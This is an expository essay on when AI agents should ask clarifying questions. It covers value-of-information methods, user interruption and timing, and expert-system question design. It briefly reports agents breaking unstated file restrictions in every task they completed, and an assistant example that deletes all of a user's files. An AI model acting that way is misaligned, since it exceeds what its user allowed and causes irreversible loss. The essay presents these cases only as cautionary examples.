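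The researchers tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a right guess was worth 1. In a medical version with 15 possible diseases, a right diagnosis was worth 10. In a flight-booking task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a simulated online shop, it had to buy a product after the researchers deleted details such as size or colour from the request.

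The competing agents asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they were ready, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and compared their method with whichever did best. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would not know the best setting in advance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined, the results at five costs per question were:

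| Cost per question | Best competing agent | Its utility | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Asks until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Asks until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Asks five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Asks until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Asks nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables look a little less favourable. The method lost at the two highest costs here. In a further 12 comparisons, covering both models at costs of 0.01 and 0.05, it won seven, tied two and lost three by small margins. One of those losses was to an agent that always asked as many questions as the rules allowed.

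When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the value-of-information agent asked so many questions that its utility fell below zero. It must have overestimated the value of the answers, because an agent with accurate estimates would not lose utility on average by asking.

The method took account of stakes. When the penalty for asking rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the Gemini agent cut its average number of questions about an animal from 8.5 to 4.2, but about a diagnosis only from 7.6 to 7.0. The GPT-4.1 agent barely reacted to the higher penalty and still asked more than 11 questions about each animal.

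### Where the calculation can go wrong

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, though someone still has to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. In the experiments, the researchers chose these numbers themselves and did not measure how much effort a question demands from a person. A sales manager is unlikely to tell her agent that a right report is worth 10 and a question carries a penalty of 1, but she might be able to say how many questions she would answer to avoid one wrong report. That would be enough in the two-report example, where only the ratio of the two numbers matters.

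The penalty for asking was also the same for every question in these experiments, although the tenth question in a row probably annoys a user more than the first. Dong and colleagues point out that the formula would work with a more realistic penalty. The value of an answer also changes during a long task, because the agent may already have done work that the answer would make useless.

The model estimates these probabilities, and its errors carry over into the decision. If the true probabilities for the report are 0.7 and 0.3 but an overconfident agent estimates 0.95 and 0.05, it will value a perfect answer at 0.5 instead of 3 and go ahead when it should ask. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes did more harm.

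Finally, the agent looks only one question ahead, so it may guess when asking two questions would be better. Suppose it has no idea which of two quarters the manager means or which of two sales databases she wants it to use, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A report is worth 10 if both are right and 0 otherwise, and each question reduces utility by 3. Acting now has an expected utility of 2.5. Asking one question first would give 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent guesses. Asking two would give 10 − 6 = 4. Looking further ahead would fix this but require much more computation, because every possible answer leads to a new set of possible questions. Asking about both points in a single question might be simpler.

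### Thresholds and ratings

A confidence threshold is easier to use, and for some tasks it gives the same decisions. Suppose a right result is worth U and a wrong one 0, a question costs c, and the user always answers correctly. If the likeliest reading has probability p, the question is worth (1 − p)U, so the agent should ask when

$$
p < 1 - \frac{c}{U}
$$

If asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and the report is worth 10, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90%. For a report worth 100, the threshold rises to 99%, and for a report worth 1 it falls to zero, so the agent should never ask. A fixed threshold of 90% is therefore right only when the stakes are ten times the penalty. It may work well in a program that does a single kind of task, but an agent that both picks chart colours and files reports with regulators needs more than one threshold.

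Dong and colleagues give an example with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, an agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions, although its guess was already right after eight. In the medical task, it reached the same threshold after nine questions and stopped with a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent stopped earlier in the animal game and asked several more questions in the medical task.

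*Knowing When to Ask*, an essay about a 2026 conference paper, proposes a rule that needs neither a threshold nor numerical utilities. The language model rates asking a question on the same scale as every other available action, and the agent asks if asking gets the highest rating. The essay calls this self-gated clarification.

The test was customs classification, in which an agent has to find a product's code in a tree of about 30,000 categories. The agent chooses one branch at a time, and a wrong choice near the top puts the right code out of reach. The ratings distinguish two situations that a single confidence score would merge. In one, every branch gets a low rating, so the agent has no acceptable way to continue. In the other, one branch looks good, but asking still gets a higher rating.

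The researchers tested nine language models and measured how often an agent's next step was correct after it asked a question. Agents that asked mostly when every branch looked bad were correct 50% of the time, compared with 74% for agents that asked mostly when they already had a good candidate. The essay treats this difference as a sign that stronger agents ask more useful questions. However, an agent with a good candidate would often have taken the correct step without asking, so the comparison does not show how much the questions helped.

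Accuracy on the full ten-digit code rose by up to 16.2 percentage points when the agents received ideal answers. When the researchers made the answers worse, accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but the agents asked at nearly the same places in the tree. An agent can choose well where to ask and still do badly because the answers are poor. A value-of-information agent that expected poor answers would ask less often.

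Rating everything on one scale lets the agent compare a question directly with its alternatives. But nobody can check how the model weighed the stakes and the user's time. If the user becomes busier, a developer can raise c in Dong and colleagues' formula. With ratings, the developer can only describe the change to the model and hope it adjusts the ratings by the right amount.

### How people make the same choice

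People also ask more when a mistake would have worse consequences, but they do not follow the formula exactly. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 125 people read short scenes. In one scene, a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. Participants knew either that the customer almost certainly wanted one of the two kinds or that both were equally likely. They could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer was looking for.

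With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they did not know the customer's preference. With four, not knowing didn't make them more likely to ask, but they listed all the drinks more often. Listing four drinks takes little effort and is useful whatever the customer wants, much like sending the manager both reports.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the results with expected regret, which is the average loss from taking the best available action now instead of the one that full information would recommend. It equals the value of a perfect answer. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret R:

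$$
P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(R-c)}}
$$

The estimates from the participants' choices were τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. The effort of listing everything was 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four, on a scale where the ideal answer is worth 1. When the customer's preference is unknown, listing everything is the best immediate answer, so these are also the values of R. The formula gives about a 62% chance of asking with eight drinks and 44% with four. Versions of the model that ignored either the effort or the uncertainty fitted the data worse.

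In the second experiment, 120 people imagined receiving an instruction, such as a friend's request to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each possible action. They rated asking about 20 points higher with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. By the value-of-information calculation, the third cabinet should make a question more valuable, because a random choice is wrong two times out of three instead of half the time.

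The rating for opening a cabinet without asking fell by about 26 points with the second cabinet and another 8 with the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people use a rough threshold to decide whether to ask and a finer comparison to choose among actions. But part of the gradual fall may come from the study's design. Participants rated each cabinet separately, so someone who meant to open one at random would have rated each of three cabinets lower than each of two.

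How serious a mistake would be mattered less than whether there was uncertainty. When a wrong choice was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by only 4.5 points and the rating for acting fell by 6.6. The situations were imagined, and participants might be more careful in real ones. The experiments also did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so they can't show how people behave when the person with the answer is busy or impatient.

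### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that handles requests to delete customer records might do well on average and still destroy something irreplaceable. If each of its actions has a 99.9% chance of being safe, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a catastrophe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can learn to avoid catastrophic mistakes by consulting a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system. The agent asks what the mentor would do in the current situation, rather than what the mentor meant by a request, and the mentor shows it the action. The agent must still decide when to ask and when to act, because it should need less help over time.

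At each step t, the agent sees a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks. The number μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π^m(x) is the action the mentor would take. Multiplying these chances over all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

$$
R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)
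$$ 

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps has regret that approaches 1 in the worst case as the number of steps, T, grows. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into more regions than the agent has questions. In each region, either of two actions may be the safe one, and asking in one region reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

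Their main theorem shows that the agent can succeed under these conditions:

- A mentor with a fixed policy is always available. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor is unsafe.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, borrowing the mentor's action from one for the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.
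- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn. It must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations do not cluster too tightly in any small region. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions a class of policies can produce.

The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question then approach zero as the number of steps T grows. This rule does not require the agent to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which an overconfident model might badly underestimate.

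Over realistic periods, the theorem still allows a great many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. Describing an office task would take far more than ten numbers.

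A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

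### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. An earlier version contained the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this rule as a guideline, which users and developers can override.

OpenAI (2025, version of 27 October) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An action is sensitive in this sense if a different reading of the request would call for a different action, which is also when the user's answer would be useful. The rule leaves the model to judge how much a question would inconvenience the user.

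OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), this revision organizes the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and clarifies how models should interpret that intent and use judgement in unfamiliar situations. The announcement does not mention clarifying questions, so it does not show whether the 2025 wording still applies.

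## Choosing the moment to ask in a long task

An agent can ask a worthwhile question too late. Suppose the manager's agent assumes calendar quarters, collects the figures, draws the charts, writes the summary and only then asks which quarter she meant. If she says "fiscal", it has to redo most of that work. Answering before the agent started would have taken her no longer and would have avoided the rework. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same case in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, where an agent spends 30 actions on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

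### Why answers lose value

Gulati and colleagues put an upper limit on what an answer can be worth once work has begun. Let d be the kind of information that is missing, t the moment the answer arrives, and C_d(t) the agent's commitment, meaning the share of its work that already depends on the missing information. Then

$$
VoI_d(t) \le VoI_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t))
$$

Suppose the report takes 20 actions and an answer at the start would be worth 3. If six of the first eight actions used a guess about the quarter, commitment after those eight is 6/20 = 0.3, and an answer at that point can be worth at most 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1.

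This example measures commitment against the whole task. Gulati and colleagues define it as a fraction of the actions taken so far, which seems too strict. If the agent's very first action depended on the quarter, commitment would already be 1 and an answer would have no value, even though the agent would have only one action to redo. The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. It can't unsend an email to the board, but it can redraw a chart if it has time.

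The predicted growth of commitment is based on how tasks usually unfold, not on direct measurement. The goal shapes nearly everything the agent does, so an answer about it should lose value quickly as the task proceeds. A missing input, such as the name of a database, affects only some steps, and the agent may find it by searching. The agent may not notice a missing constraint until after breaking it.

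### Supplying the answer at different moments

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues ran four models on 84 task variants with information removed, for more than 6,000 runs in all. The researchers supplied the missing fact in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The models could not ask questions. The message arrived after the model had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it needed when it had the full request. In other runs, the model had the full request from the start or never got the missing fact.

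The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tool-use tasks that take 6 to 20 actions, while SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs that take up to 121 actions.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
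|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the full request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

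On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal was almost as valuable 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but by 30% it had lost three quarters of its value. Because these tasks are short, the 10% point nearly always comes after the first action, so the agent had to learn the goal almost immediately. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When they learned this at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

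Answers about inputs lost value more slowly, partly because agents that explored a database often found the right table themselves. The constraint figures for MCP-Atlas are no help in judging timing, because the models did no better with the full request than with one that left out the constraint.

Each column is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Timing made no clear difference on a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. Its tasks were so hard that the success rate with the full request never exceeded 29%.

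Gulati and colleagues' results contradict their abstract's claim that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Across three benchmarks, an answer supplied 70% or 90% of the way through the task did better than no answer in 12 of 22 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in six. On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint supplied at 90% raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and a goal supplied then raised it from 0.46 to 0.71. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal made practically no difference. The clearest case of harm is the input supplied at 90% on MCP-Atlas (0.25 against 0.33 with no answer), a difference of about two cases in 28.

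An agent that has missed the best moment to ask should therefore usually still ask. The better argument for asking early is that it reduces wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before an answer that came 10% of the way through the task, but 21.7% of those taken before an answer that came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures overstate the waste somewhat, because some of those actions taught the agent something useful.

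### When agents actually ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask during 100 sessions each of TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results apply to office tasks, these questions came far too late to help with a missing goal.

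The models reached even these rates with help from the prompt, which warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Every task lacked some information, so GPT-5.2's rate of 52% doesn't show that it asked too much, although Gulati and colleagues label it an over-clarifier. Its questions may have been less useful than Claude's, since it completed 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude completed 11%, but the two models differ in many other ways.

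Newer models have replaced all three. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on browser tasks in which simulated users phrased requests in their own words and often left things out. The nine, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one per five runs. A fifth of the runs used the full original request, which left less to ask about. Only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had omitted.

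How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, with four harnesses. On underspecified tasks, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The choice of model made less difference, so a model's rate in one harness is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

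In everyday use, agents may ask more as the work gets harder. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

### Asking before the start or on discovery

Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within the first few actions and raise questions about inputs before the halfway point. The manager's agent should confirm the quarter and the format before it does anything else. It can look through the sales databases before asking which one to use, since it may find that one has been empty for years and can be ruled out.

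An agent that asks all its questions at the start doesn't yet know what it will need, and requiring it to ask doesn't solve that problem. Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. On requests in the users' own words, task completion barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On website actions for which the agent already had the full original instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user answered with new constraints. Completion was still scored against the original instruction, so some of that drop may come from agents following the new constraints.

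Waiting to ask until missing information becomes obvious works badly for constraints. When Huang and colleagues left out restrictions such as which files were off limits, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke the unstated restrictions in every task they completed. The agents saw no sign of a problem, so they had little reason to stop and ask.

A sensible compromise, which Huang and colleagues recommend to harness developers, is to ask before the first action that depends on the answer. Questions about the goal therefore nearly always come at the start, while a question about who should receive the finished report may wait until the last step. The agent should ask earlier if the user is about to become unreachable. If the manager hands over the task at six in the evening and wants the report by morning, the agent should ask about the distribution list before she leaves.

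Some gaps in a request become apparent only when the user sees the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. The agents asked for confirmation either only at the end or also at intermediate points chosen to minimize the expected total time. Intermediate confirmation cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Participants were checking finished steps, so the result doesn't apply directly to clarifying questions. But in an earlier interview, one participant said that a pause would have given them a chance to explain what they had meant.

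### Interrupting the user

The best time for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the user. Studies of office work showed this long before language models. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the effect of an interruption depends on when in a task it comes. Mark and colleagues (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people worked faster but under more stress. Mutlu, in *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture based partly on Horvitz's principles, lists deep concentration as a reason for a system to wait. He gives the example of the messaging program Slack, which shows the sender that it is 2:30 a.m. for the recipient and offers to deliver the message in the morning.

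The first minute or so after a request is often a good time to ask, because the user is still thinking about the task and may have nothing else to do. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes how people sit idle for short, unpredictable periods while an agent works. A question asked during such a pause doesn't interrupt other work, but the user may be in a meeting if the agent waits twenty minutes to ask.

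Asking several questions in one message interrupts her only once. Suppose each interruption takes two minutes of her time and each answer takes one. Three separate questions then take nine minutes, while three in one message take five. But many systems ask only one question at a time. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for instance, allows a single concise question, which must not repeat an earlier one or concern anything the agent could look up. This makes sense in a live conversation, where another question takes little extra effort and the first answer may make the second unnecessary. For example, if the manager wants a spreadsheet, the agent needn't ask which slide template to use.

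If a manager reads her messages twice a day, the agent should group all its open questions that don't depend on each other. It shouldn't hold back an urgent question in case others turn up. It should also keep the list short, because people answer carelessly when they have too many questions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review an agent's approval requests less well when the requests are too frequent or come under time pressure, and the same probably applies to clarifying questions.

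Grouping is harder when several agents work for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent can't tell how urgent its question is from its own task alone. In the paper's example, two agents are handling purchases for a manager. The first purchase is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact in old records. The second is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two questions, the manager should answer the first one first. If a third agent has a question that only she can answer, she should start with the second, because the first agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for the third. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that accounted for such conflicts reduced the total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to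 ask.

### Working while the question is open

While waiting for a reply, an agent can do the work that both readings of the request require, or keep looking for the answer on its own. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question.

Wang and colleagues calculate when this makes early questions worthwhile. Suppose the missing fact has a 50% chance of being on file, where one search would find it, and the manager has a 50% chance of being available in any period. The agent has one period of other work left. The penalty is 1 for each period of delay, each notification and each answer, and 0.1 for each search.

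The expected cost is 3.60 if the agent searches first and asks only when the search fails, and 3.55 if it asks at once. When the manager is available, she answers while the agent does its other work. When she isn't, the agent searches, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. An agent with no other work should search first, because asking early would only shorten its wait. Having other work is thus a reason to ask sooner.

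The advantage in this example is tiny, and the manager has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%. If the burden of each answer were more than 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should search first. The calculation also holds only if the agent knows which parts of the task are unaffected. An agent that wrongly believes its charts don't depend on the quarter will do work it has to throw away.

### When no reply comes

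In Wang and colleagues' model, the manager always replies eventually, but a real manager may be unavailable. Huang and colleagues never answered their agents' questions. They estimated the effect of replies by substituting results from runs in which the agent had the full request. When the goal was missing from the request, they estimated that replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a reply supplies everything the agent lacks, but it suggests how much an agent can lose when nobody answers.

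The agent can use the value of information to decide how long to wait. If her answer about the quarter is worth 3 and there is a 50% chance that she will reply within the next hour, waiting that hour has an expected benefit of 1.5. The agent should wait if an hour's delay does less harm than that. The longer she is silent, the more likely it is that she is away. Once the chance of a reply within the next hour drops to 10%, the expected benefit is only 0.3, and the agent should probably stop waiting. One reminder may be worthwhile if she could have missed the question, but each further reminder interrupts her again.

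While an agent waits for an answer, it should take only steps it can reverse. For example, if a user hasn't replied when asked which quarter a fiscal report should cover, the agent can draft the report, put "February to April, not yet confirmed" at the top and leave the question open. It should not send the draft to the board, because she has neither confirmed the quarter nor given permission to send it. If every remaining step is irreversible, the agent should stop, save its work and say what it is waiting for.

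The user's reply may still arrive after the agent has moved on, and patching the existing result can introduce new errors. In one of Gulati and colleagues' tasks, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures had to be in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written, and some introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting that lowered their scores. Rebuilding the affected parts from the original data takes longer but avoids these errors.

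## Choosing the question and wording it in concepts the user shares

The sales manager's agent could ask "Which period convention applies?" or "January to March, or February to April?" Both address the same gap in her request, but only the second, which names months, is easy for her to answer. An agent that has decided to ask must choose which gap to ask about and word the question so that the user understands it as intended. Designers of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists, faced both problems decades before language models.

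### Questions the user can answer

A medical expert system may contain hundreds of rules about diseases and symptoms but nothing about the particular patient who is using it. The patient has that information but doesn't know which parts matter or how to phrase them for the system. David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a simple solution in *Querying the User*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The system works backwards from the statement it has to prove. It looks for a rule that would establish the statement, then tries to prove each condition of that rule. When it reaches an elementary statement, called an atom, there are three possibilities:

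- The designer doesn't expect the user to know whether the atom is true, so the system never asks.
- The user may know but hasn't said yet, so the system asks and records the answer.
- The user has already answered, so the system uses the recorded answer and doesn't ask again.

An atom is "askable" if the user may know whether it is true when the program runs. In Poole and Mackworth's example, two switches, s1 and s2, control one light, which is on when both switches are up or both are down. The program's designer knows the wiring, which the user can't see, so it goes into the rules. The switch positions are askable because the user can see them and the designer doesn't know what they will be when the program runs.

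Suppose the user wants to know whether a light is on. The system first tries the rule that the light is on if switches s1 and s2 are both up, and asks whether s1 is up. The user says no. The system then tries the rule that the light is on if both switches are down, and asks about each switch. The user says that both are down, so the system concludes that the light is on. It doesn't ask about a third switch in the house, because that switch controls a different light.

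Most people would find it odd to be asked "Is switch s1 down?" just after saying that it isn't up. *Querying Users and Other Knowledge Sources*, another section of the textbook, explains that the system asks about both positions because nothing in its knowledge base relates "up" to "down". Adding a rule that a switch that isn't up must be down, which the user already knows, would make the second question unnecessary.

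The example also assumes that the user knows which switch is s1. A question is useful only if the user can understand what it refers to and observe the answer. "Is the switch at the top of the stairs up?" would be better than "Is up_s1 true?", and "Is wire w3 live?" would be useless to anyone without a voltmeter. The 2023 edition of *Querying the User* suggests that an ontology defining the system's terms, or a picture on which users can click, may help with the vocabulary. Even with these aids, it would be unreasonable to ask for every fact that might matter. Poole and Mackworth point out that a patient with a sore left knee shouldn't have to report that her left elbow is fine. She may find it easier to say what is unusual and let the system assume that the rest is normal.

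AILog, the program that runs these examples, accepts more replies than yes and no. According to its manual, *Ask-the-user*, the user can type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "unknown", in which case AILog tries to work out the answer from its own rules. It can also ask once for a value, such as a person's age, instead of asking a yes-or-no question about each possible age. AILog is designed to consult the user before its own rules, on the assumption that the user knows best. An agent that can search the company's files should usually search them before asking, since a search takes none of the user's time.

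A language model has no list of the facts its user can be asked about, so it has to judge what the user is likely to know. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from 500 reports of software problems. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote clarifying questions about the shortened reports. GPT-5 then classed a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, such as the web address in an error message, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed. The original report is only a rough guide to what its writer knows, because people leave out things they know and paste in error messages they don't understand.

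Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated which missing information hurt a coding agent's performance most. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened reports. The presence of error messages and similar details had the strongest association with success, although the margins of error overlapped. If that ranking is right, error messages are worth asking about because they help the agent and the user can see them. The paper's text and table disagree about how often error information was missing (33% or 65%). The researchers say that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most, but on the table's figure, error information would be both.

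### Narrowing the candidates with an ontology

A patient who types "I sleep terribly" into a symptom checker could mean any of dozens of medical concepts. Stoilos, Wartak and colleagues (2019) built a system for such cases and describe it in *An Ontology-Based Interactive System for Understanding User Queries*. The system uses a medical ontology and statistical methods to select a small set of candidate concepts. It then groups the candidates by their properties in the ontology and asks the user about the groups until, ideally, one concept remains.

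Suppose the candidates are difficulty falling asleep, waking too early, nightmares, night sweats and sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Asking "Do you have insomnia or sleep apnoea?" requires the patient to know the diagnosis already. If the ontology records when each problem occurs, the system can instead ask whether the trouble is getting to sleep or something later in the night. The patient can answer this without having heard of apnoea, and her answer still helps the system find the right medical term.

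The method depends on how complete the ontology is. If it records that apnoea affects breathing but not that snoring does, a user who snores could truthfully answer yes to a question about breathing and thereby eliminate snoring, the right candidate. Stoilos and colleagues describe such gaps as a well-known weakness of ontologies. They fill some of them beforehand by extracting properties from text, and report encouraging results from a preliminary evaluation.

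A robot can also work out the relevant properties from what it sees. In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a simulated robot to find "the cabinet" in a home that has several. The robot normally explores until it has found five candidates. It picks the two that look most alike and searches for a feature they share and the others lack, such as standing in a bathroom. It then asks whether the user's cabinet has it and discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. The feature needn't be unique to the right cabinet, as long as it divides the remaining candidates. If the answers eliminate every candidate, the robot goes back to exploring, because it may not have seen the right cabinet yet.

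Kwon and colleagues compared this with two methods that ask open questions, such as what surrounds the cabinet. The table gives the results for one of their three test sets. The methods rank in the same order on the other two.

| Method | Searches that succeeded | Questions | Length of the user's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about each object as the robot finds it | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 tokens |
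| Open questions after the robot has found several objects | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 tokens |
| Yes-or-no questions that divide the objects | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 tokens |

The simulated user answered open questions with long descriptions, but much of what it described also fit the wrong cabinets. The yes-or-no questions were more useful because the robot already had information about how its candidates differed. About three quarters of its searches still failed.

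### Matching the user's words to the system's terms

An ontology can also show a system which of the user's words need clarifying. AquaLog, a question-answering system from the 2000s, answers questions in English from a knowledge base about a university department. Lopez, Uren and colleagues explain in *AquaLog* that the system turns a question into triples, each containing two things and a relation between them. For "What is the homepage of Peter?", the triple consists of an unknown value, the relation "homepage" and the name "Peter". To replace these words with terms from the ontology, AquaLog compares spellings, looks up synonyms in the dictionary WordNet, and checks which relations the ontology allows between the two things.

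AquaLog asks the user only if several possibilities remain. If a user asks for Peter's homepage, AquaLog asks which Peter they mean, because the department has more than one. The ontology has no relation called "homepage", so AquaLog also asks whether the user means "has-web-address". If the user asks for the homepage of the Peter who has an interest in the semantic web, AquaLog doesn't ask which Peter, because only one has that interest on record. "Who takes the database course?" could refer to the lecturers who teach the course or the students who study it. The ontology contains both relations, so AquaLog lets the user choose.

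In a test with 45 questions, AquaLog could answer 17 without help. The other 28 needed one to three rounds of clarification each, 43 in total. AquaLog can reduce the number of rounds by remembering the user's choices.

In a separate test, ten members of the department, none of whom had worked on AquaLog, wrote 69 questions. The researchers counted 40 as handled correctly, but these included seven that the ontology didn't cover and ten for which it contained no data, so only 23 produced an answer. Some of the failures were mistakes that AquaLog didn't detect. For "How can I contact Vanessa?", it matched "contact" to "employment-contract-type" because the words look alike. There appeared to be a single good match, so AquaLog didn't ask the user to clarify.

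### Choosing the most useful question

When several questions would narrow the candidates, the agent can compare them by information gain, which is the amount by which it expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its belief:

$$
IG(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y)\,H(b_y)
$$

Here b is the agent's belief before the question, b_y its belief after the answer y, and p(y) the probability of that answer. Suppose a symptom checker is considering eight equally likely conditions. The entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A question that splits them into four and four leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits whatever the patient says, so its information gain is 1 bit. A question that separates one condition from the other seven leaves nothing to find out with probability 1/8, and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits with probability 7/8. Its information gain is

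$$
3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}
$$

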